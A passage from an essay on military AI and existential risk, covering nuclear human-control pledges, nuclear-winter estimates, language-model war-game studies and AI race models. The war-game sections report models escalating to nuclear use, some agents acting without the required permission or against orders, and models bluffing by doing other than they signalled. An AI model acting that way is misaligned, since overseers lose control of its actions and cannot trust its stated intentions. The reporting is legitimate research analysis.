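If leaders use the time that AI saves to deliberate, the risk of nuclear war falls, but if armed forces use it to act sooner, opponents will feel that they have to speed up as well. Kimball expects a faster tempo, and competition between rivals makes that plausible. The risk also depends on what the AI is used for. Software that finds another country's submarines threatens that country, while software that finds a fault in a country's own radar threatens nobody, so an argument against the submarine-hunting software is not an argument against the radar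 software.

### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Occasion | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | will "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" |
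| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | human judgement and involvement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
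| France | Joint paper with the United Kingdom and United States, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | supports "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

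These promises address the danger of a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, which governments already seem least inclined to create. They do much less about the advice given to the person in charge. The Chinese and Indian statements cover only the decision. The paper that France signed also covers the steps that inform the decision, but an AI system could still write the assessment as long as a person took some part in the process. RAND researchers had already pointed out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. Kimball describes a president with minutes to act who receives a list of possible strikes drawn up by software. If the president picked one, a government could claim to have kept most of the promises in the table.

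AI could also influence the decision long before a crisis. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center imagines planners running ten simulations, in six of which an AI system finds that a pre-emptive strike is the best move. That result may then affect how they judge a real threat. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, already uses AI. Its head told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

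A stricter pledge would set conditions on AI advice. European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know which assessments AI has produced, be able to challenge them, and have the time and authority to disregard them. No pledge in the table includes those conditions. The nuclear powers have not agreed on a definition of human control and, according to the Arms Control Association, are not discussing how to enforce it. The pledges also leave out conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, so the swarms over Kaliningrad would not break any of them. For such weapons, SIPRI (2026) observes, the United States refers to human "judgement" over the use of force rather than human control.

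### Would nuclear war be existential?

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American war plans during the Cold War, recalled projections that a US first strike would cause up to 600 million casualties worldwide, far above the threshold for a global catastrophe. Those plans did not account for nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years.

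Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known recent estimates of famine after a nuclear war in *Nature Food* in 2022. They calculated how much food would remain if smoke cooled the climate and international trade in food stopped. A war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons could starve about 250 million people within two years. In their larger versions of that war, more than two billion would die, and a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. These figures depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Modellers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found in 2018 that a regional war would send much less soot that high than earlier work had assumed. The estimates also depend on how well survivors would adapt, which no one can test.

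A nuclear war that killed five billion people would still leave more than a billion alive. In 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They judged that firing every nuclear warhead in the world would most likely not cause extinction, because the explosions could not reach everyone, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed off the dinosaurs. The RAND researchers did not rule out extinction from AI in general. Maas and colleagues cite other analyses which suggest that humanity might survive even a war that killed more than 99.99% of people, leaving fewer than 800,000 alive.

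Maas and colleagues also report the opposing view that, even if people survived, a collapse on this scale could lead to a slower extinction or to a rebuilt society with much worse prospects. This possibility is why nuclear war remains part of the existential-risk argument, but nobody has shown that either outcome is likely.

The evidence therefore supports calling the likely outcome of this route a global catastrophe rather than extinction. Such a catastrophe is far more plausible than a worldwide drone massacre, since nuclear weapons already exist and governments have plans for using them. Military AI is an indirect risk factor for existential catastrophe, because it may make nuclear war more likely, and nuclear war may make an unrecoverable collapse more likely. The case that it makes nuclear war more likely is strongest for AI that searches for nuclear forces, attacks the networks they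 depend on or returns fire without waiting for people. The case is weakest for AI that checks a country's own warning systems, because such AI could make nuclear war less likely.

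## What war games played by language models show

The pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons barely address the advice those people receive, some of which may come from language models. Nobody can safely test such a model in a real nuclear crisis, so since 2024 researchers have had models play leaders, or their advisers, in simulated ones. Some people already treat the results as evidence about real armed forces. For example, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list the earlier experiments among the current risks of military AI because they think military systems will probably share the weaknesses of other AI systems. How far that inference holds depends on what the models had to do in each experiment.

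### The early experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports on simulations of eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations, one without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

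All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear strikes, while strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. But a country run by a model takes many actions, so GPT-3.5's 0.2% amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes per game in the situation with no initial conflict. A few very violent games may account for most of those strikes.

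GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Companies do not normally sell models in this form, but Rivera and colleagues point out that removing safety training seems easy.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The experts and the models agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to give the team's decision. The study shows that models can be more aggressive than experts, but it doesn't show that they generally are.

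In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as agents under someone else's authority. Some agents took catastrophic actions, including nuclear strikes, without being told to, and the rate varied widely between models. In further tests, some agents acted without the required permission or against orders. This disobedience is the most alarming result, because requiring a person's permission is a safeguard only if the agent obeys. Stronger reasoning did not remove the risk.

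### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most elaborate game, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Each game had two nuclear-armed states, loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and each state was led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

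1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It wrote a public signal of what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and usually shifted territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from 30 actions on a scale from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw a description of each action but not its number on the scale. A large enough lead in territory won the game outright.

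Payne separated signals from actions in order to measure bluffing. When the stakes were low, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle of the ladder, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions went further than its signals. GPT-5.2 was more likely to do less than it had announced.

At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts and forward deployments, in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but the true rate may be somewhat lower. His figure counts every rung from a single tactical strike upwards, and two of the higher rungs are only threats to destroy cities, so a model that jumped straight to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon.

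All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring three times in the tournament. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing said that whichever side struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that simulates accidents.

Under that rule, every action on a nuclear rung carried a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action up by one to three rungs, and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one rung below all-out war. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below. Some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text makes clear that it was not. The two cases are therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.2 would start a nuclear holocaust on purpose,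 but better evidence that it would escalate far enough for a single accident to cause one.

The ladder included eight concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, and this made up about 7% of moves. Payne classes it as a return to the status quo and concludes that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal. In a real crisis, though, a government that ordered all its forces back might well appear to be backing down.

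The rules also gave the models little reason to concede. A concession usually lost ground immediately, and the game could not end in a negotiated settlement. One briefing warned that backing down would drive away allies, and another that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Even so, the losing models' failure to try even a small conciliatory gesture is striking. But a leader who could trade a withdrawal for a lasting agreement would face a different choice from the one the models faced.

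Time pressure seems to have mattered a lot, at least for GPT-5.2. It reached the rung for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, while its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne suspects that safety training had given GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute prohibition. But the deadline games also had different stories, including a threatened coup and an imminent nuclear attack, and Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Either way, testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it seem far more restrained than it was in the deadline games.

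### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses single multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 scenarios: 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's place and varied the wording, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

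The escalation questions offered five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat, and nuclear use. The share of answers choosing either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these were nuclear threats, which made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

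A nuclear threat is much less serious than a nuclear strike, but it can still make a crisis worse. In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisory software that suggests nuclear threats this readily could help make them normal.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Such differences could reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than prejudice. Pakistan, for example, openly relies on the threat of early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser who knew this should answer differently for Pakistan than for India. Extra sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike made less difference,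 at most about eight percentage points.

The models' inconsistency is more troubling. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some disagreements were minor, such as a conventional threat versus conventional force. But on 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness in each answer and shuffled the order of the options every time, but neither gives a good adviser a reason to switch between a nuclear threat and something milder.

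### Why the rates differ so much

Another experiment published in August 2026 shows how much the results depend on the war game's design. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises Alpha, a fictional state fighting a rival, Beta, over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds of escalation have already taken place, and the model chooses Alpha's last move. A launch wins immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win. The prompt does not mention civilians.

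GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its record varies enormously.

| Study | Task | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Games of many turns between two nuclear powers | Reached the rung for tactical nuclear use, or a higher one, in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions with five options, about real states | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
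| Touchent | One last move against a rival without nuclear weapons | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Part of the gap is a matter of counting. Payne asks whether something happened at any point in a game, while Jensen and colleagues ask how often it appears in separate answers. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made 32 decisions between them. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

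1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

Decisions in a real game are not independent, because one side's escalation provokes the other's. But the calculation shows that a model which almost never recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer could still be involved in one fairly often when crises are long.

Incentives explain more of the difference. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move, and Payne's rules usually rewarded the side that escalated further, and some of the games had a deadline. The benchmark has no score or winner. It also uses real countries, which have their own histories and doctrines. In a follow-up sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues did not run the same scenarios with invented countries, so the size of the effect of using real ones is unknown.

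The options offered to the models also affect the results. Two of the benchmark's five escalation options are nuclear, so a model choosing at random would pick one of them 40% of the time. Every model was well below that rate. On arms control, the models could only cooperate or refuse, and GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. But when the researchers added "None of the above" for a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating with conditions. Many of the original refusals may therefore have come from models that had no way to offer conditional cooperation.

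### From a game to a real crisis

The first doubt about applying these results to real armed forces is that the models were playing a role. Touchent found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but cooperated when the question was presented as a move in an academic board game. A model that launches under those conditions may be treating the strike only as a move in a game. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and not revealing that the world was simulated. However, the eight countries in their simulation were named after colours, which made it less convincing.

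This objection is strongest against the claim that a model would launch real weapons if it had the chance. It is weaker against concerns about using models as advisers, because a military staff would also give a model a role, an objective and a set of options. Planners who used a model to play through possible wars would be asking for the behaviour seen in these experiments, and its moves might influence what they later thought was sensible.

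A second problem is that only one of these studies, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with people in the same game. Rivera and colleagues cite research suggesting that people in similar war games are more cautious than models, and that heavily computerised games tended to produce more use of nuclear weapons even before language models. Payne compares the models with real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, and suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Another explanation Payne offers is that the taboo on using nuclear weapons has never faced enough pressure to break.

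The comparison with 1962 isn't quite fair, since Kennedy and Khrushchev could have killed millions of people, while the models were only playing a game. People playing a game might also be freer with nuclear weapons than real leaders are. In the RAND war game, human players with AI advice chose to sink a crewed submarine. The existential argument depends on whether a government advised by a language model is more likely to start a nuclear war than the same government without one. A nuclear-threat rate of 15% can't show this unless we also know how often human advisers would make the same threat.

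Launch rates also depend on a prompt's wording, so a rate from one version is weak evidence of how the model would behave under another. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Alpha is already certain to win, so a launch would be pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to carry out all analysis in English, the English rate rose to 93%. The same instruction with "Japanese" in place of "English" gave 37%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the differences are too large to be chance.

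The results also go out of date quickly. The newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Rivera and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4, from the same company, was among the least. A newer model could be more or less dangerous than its predecessor, and the tests differ too much from year to year to show a trend.

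In 2026, a false report from a language model led US forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship. None of the games tests for this kind of failure, because the researchers supply the facts and observe what the model does with them. A model could pass every one of these tests and still produce false evidence that starts a crisis.

### Inconsistency as a reason for caution

Jensen and colleagues conclude that advice which changes when someone repeats the question is no basis for a decision with such high stakes. A sceptic might instead say that answers which change with the language, the deadline or a second attempt reveal no real tendency to escalate, and so give no reason for alarm. But Rivera and colleagues had already argued, when discussing sudden escalation, that safeguards are hard to design against behaviour with no predictable pattern.

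This is a better argument than the one from high launch rates because it depends only on the models being about as erratic in real work as they are in tests, not on the games being realistic. But it is incomplete, because human advisers change their minds too, and the benchmark has no human answers for comparison. A staff could also reduce the inconsistency by asking a model the same question a hundred times and taking the most common answer, which would be impractical with a human adviser.

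Repeating a question would reduce the effect of chance, but not the influence of a deadline or the language the model reasons in, because those push every run in the same direction. A consistent model is not necessarily safe, either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. These results are a good reason not to let a language model act alone in a nuclear crisis, and a reason to test any model that advises on one with many versions of the same question. They do not measure how much such advice would raise the chance of war.

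A closer experiment would give teams of experienced officials the same crisis, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare how far each group escalated. Jensen and colleagues call for research of this kind, including human answers to their own scenarios and studies of how people and models make decisions together. They also want researchers to test complete systems, with the instructions, documents and tools a ministry would give them, because these systems could behave quite differently from the bare models in the benchmark.

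## How military competition weakens safety

An erratic AI adviser or a swarm that fires too soon is dangerous only if a government deploys it, and competition may lead governments to do that too early. A state that fears falling behind could deploy advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it, and its rivals could then rush for the same reason. Some researchers therefore think the greatest danger is the race itself rather than any particular weapon.

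### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. The model uses these quantities:

- Capability (c) is a team's skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
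- Safety (s) is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- Hostility (e) measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

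Take two teams that know nothing about their own or each other's capability, with µ and e both equal to 1. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n for n teams. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice:

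s = µ/(en) = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5.

Half of such races end in disaster. Both teams would do better if both took full precautions, because each would still win half the time and every win would be safe. But a team that took full precautions while the other carried on as before would be less likely to win.

The paper's formulas give the chance of disaster in other races, again with µ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone's capability is known |
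|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility makes a large difference, and in these examples so does the number of teams. More surprisingly, knowing about their own or their rivals' capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, because the winner is then probably very capable and doesn't need to take risks.

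The percentages depend on the chosen values of µ and e, so they are not forecasts. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that coming first brings an enormous advantage. Either assumption could be wrong when the teams are armed forces.

### Ten per cent against ninety-nine

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the standard version of the argument that military competition weakens safety. They imagine leaders who believe that more autonomous weapons bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. They argue that rational leaders might accept the 10% chance, even if it meant risking human extinction, because people at war often regard defeat as the end of everything.

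With these invented numbers, if the weapons guaranteed victory, the gamble would be worth taking as long as defeat was at least about a tenth as bad as extinction (0.10 ÷ 0.99). Defeat is almost never that bad for the world as a whole. Even if it killed every American, the deaths would be about 4% of those in an extinction. But a government that counts only its own people could consider those two outcomes equally bad. The argument is therefore strongest when leaders expect a war of annihilation, and much weaker when the likely loss is an island or a sphere of influence.

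Leaders could give up control to AI gradually rather than in one dramatic gamble. In a story that Hendrycks and colleagues tell, generals would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back, so they hand over control of retaliation a little at a time. The paper cites MonsterMind as a possible forerunner. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing this program to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and it might later have struck back with no human involved.

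Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They support this with historical analogies and reasoning about incentives, but do not estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Their conclusion also covers races between companies, so it does not imply that military competition alone would be the most likely cause.

### Is it an arms race?

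Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, has disputed the phrase "AI arms race" for years. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He then applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's test, which defines an arms race as two or more rivals of similar strength raising their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Spending normally grows 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but more than 10% in an arms race. One estimate put Pentagon spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. Scharre repeated the point to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, putting the share at about 1% and saying the Pentagon's real priority was its new fighter jet.

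Six months later, the Pentagon's budget request for 2027 included $54.6 billion for an office that works on autonomous systems, about 240 times the previous $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole request, $1.5 trillion, was 42% larger than the previous budget, well above Wallace's threshold.

Most of the money requested for autonomy, however, depended on reconciliation, a separate budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking about $50 billion this way, though it is unclear how far that sum overlaps with the original request. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only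 $4.5 billion of the budget plan would go to "collaborative autonomy", while $14.4 billion would pay for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Much of this has little to do with the advanced AI that worries Armstrong and colleagues. Still, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that, according to its technology chief, the Pentagon might give up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if the bill fails, so Scharre's remark about the fighter jet may soon be out of date.

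An arms race also requires a second country to compete, and the evidence on China is thinner. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold, and many foreign analysts think actual spending is higher. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much of it is spent on AI. In The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doubts that there is a race at all, because the two countries want such different things from AI. Chan was discussing AI in general, though, and rival armies can compete even if their economies use the technology differently.

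Scharre, who works at the Washington think tank CNAS, thinks military competition over AI is dangerous whether or not it is called a race. He describes it as a security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make another feel less safe. In 2019 he warned that the mere perception of a race could lead every country to deploy unsafe systems (CNAS, 2019). If he is right, leaders' beliefs about a race are better evidence of the danger than their spending.

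American leaders plainly believe they are racing. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memo to the renamed Pentagon, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and referred to "the AI arms race". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, and may have meant agreement among the offices involved, not the aims of AI systems. But, much as the race argument predicts, he also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

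By contrast, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, orders faster adoption but also calls for fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Experts disagree about which instruction will count for more. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift away from putting cautious governance first. Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, are more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. They see a plan that treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements and changes less in practice than its rhetoric suggests. Horowitz nevertheless doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry it out. The number of systems the Pentagon rejects or delays after testing would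 be better evidence than either document.

### Do armies want safe AI?

Armed forces have good reasons to reject an unsafe weapon. It might fail in battle or kill their own troops, and commanders want control over their forces. A 2023 Pentagon rule, as the Department of War summarises it, requires evidence that autonomous weapons are reliable under realistic conditions. NSPM-11 ordered a revision of that rule. If safer systems are also better weapons, an army can take precautions without losing its lead, and the basic trade-off in the 2013 model disappears.

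Military history suggests that the trade-off between speed and safety is real at least some of the time. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre uses this case and that of the F-35 fighter to answer the objection that armies are too slow to race, arguing that a slow bureaucracy can still rush testing. The F-35 took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

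Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members, almost a third of all deaths in the forces. That tolerance may be reasonable for aircraft, because a crash is visible, the damage is limited, and engineers can fix the fault. The US military grounded the Osprey after a fatal crash in 2000, had it redesigned, and brought it into service in 2007. If an AI system behaved well in every test and failed only in a nuclear crisis, nobody might be able to fix the fault afterward.

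An army's interest in reliability is also narrower than the public's interest in avoiding catastrophe. An army suffers directly when its drones attack its own vehicles, so it has good reason to prevent that. If its software makes an enemy fear a first strike, much of the danger falls on other people, and testing will not reveal it. Software that tracked submarines perfectly would pass every reliability test, but could still make nuclear war more likely by creating that fear. The desire for dependable weapons is therefore a real safeguard against failures that waste ammunition or kill friendly troops, but a weak one against the failures that the existential argument depends on.

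### What if only one side holds back?

The most common reply to calls for restraint is that restraint would give the lead to someone less careful. America's National Security Commission on AI expected Russia and China to field systems with less rigorous testing. If so, an American pause could mean that the first advanced military AI is also the least safe.

Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example can also cover a team that restrains itself alone, though they do not analyse that case. Suppose one team commits to full safety and the other stays at 0.5. The careful team wins only one race in eight, and the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 50% to 44%. But once the second team sees that its rival has slowed down, it no longer needs to take such large risks, and its best choice becomes a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster then falls to 12%, and the careful team has a 33%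 chance of building a safe AI first, compared with 25% when both teams were at 0.5.

This result supports restraint only if the rival notices the restraint and believes it, which is partly a problem of verification. The result also concerns a team that stays in the race. If one of the two teams dropped out instead, the other would have no reason to hurry, and in the model the danger would vanish. That might not reassure the team that dropped out, because at maximum hostility it considers a rival's certain victory as bad as a disaster. A lower risk of accidents will not persuade people who fear Chinese dominance that much, and with more than two competitors, one withdrawal would not end the race.

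Biological weapons provide a mixed precedent. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and an international ban followed in 1972. American restraint helped to create a norm that most countries have kept, but the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States could accept the risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up its main defence would be in a worse position.

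How much a pause would affect the military balance depends on how close the race is. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the best American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, while the US military was at least five years behind the laboratories in using their work. On those figures, a few extra months of testing would hardly matter, since both armies are so far from using the best AI available to them. Hegseth wants to close that gap, and his strategy requires the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. If it succeeds, a few months' delay would matter more, and the temptation to skip tests would grow.

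Scharre recommends that the United States test its systems thoroughly, spend visibly on safety so that others believe it is serious, and stop talking about an arms race. He does not conclude that it should stay out of the competition. His recommendations would address the worry about corner-cutting without giving up military AI. They would do less about his other fear, that reliable automation will make war too fast to control, and he sees no practical way to limit the speed of war.

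### A lead, or a threat to destroy one

Some strategists think the greater danger lies in not racing. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team argued that falling behind is the greatest risk and that moving first is the best deterrent, while the other worried that rapid acceleration would lead to escalation. A country with a decisive lead might not need to fight, and might also have time to be careful. In the model, a leader far ahead of its nearest rival can take full precautions. But a country must go through a period when the race is close before it can get that far ahead, and a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act before it does.

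*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on mutual deterrence rather than on one country staying ahead. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival acting alone reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task), because the winner could dominate everyone else or lose control of what it had built. Rivals would sabotage the project first. They might begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe the great powers are already in something like this position, and they oppose a secret American crash programme because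 China would probably detect it and try to stop it.

If countries are willing to sabotage a rival's AI project, a race to superintelligence is partly self-limiting, since a country that sprints ahead invites an attack. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several places. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack. Sabotage would have to come before the harm, based on a judgement that a foreign project was getting too close to superintelligence, and no clear line separates a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. A government could overestimate its rival's progress and attack needlessly, or underestimate it and act too late. Sabotage might also only delay a project, because its engineers would still know how to continue, and its owners could spread their computers over many sites or bury them.

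The most serious objection is that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent. Its supporters can answer that the threat may work without being carried out, and that spying and covert sabotage come before bombing. That is plausible when both governments are well informed and calm. But Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Hendrycks had quoted in 2023, wrote that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". The threat of sabotage will not deter a careless laboratory that believes its system is safe unless rivals can see the carelessness.

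The strategy also would not restrict most military AI, because drones, targeting software and systems that advise commanders fall well short of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang even want governments to strengthen their own forces with AI. In an interview republished by 80,000 Hours, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, makes a more modest proposal. He calls for "managed competition", in which the United States and China compete hard but keep enough guardrails to prevent a conflict. Whether those guardrails would slow the use of untested AI depends on what they are.

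### Armies and companies

Companies, not armies, build the most advanced AI. Scharre noted in 2021 that most AI funding came from private investors and little of it went into weapons. Hegseth's strategy describes a military race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and proposes to draw on hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment. Nguyen, a former senior AI official at the National Security Agency, observes that the US government is a large customer for a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

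Commercial competition can damage safety even without military involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing, which rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus. The company did too little testing and pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who announced in February 2023 that "a race starts today". The teams that Armstrong and colleagues describe are more like these companies than like armies, because they compete to build the first powerful AI rather than to use it in war.

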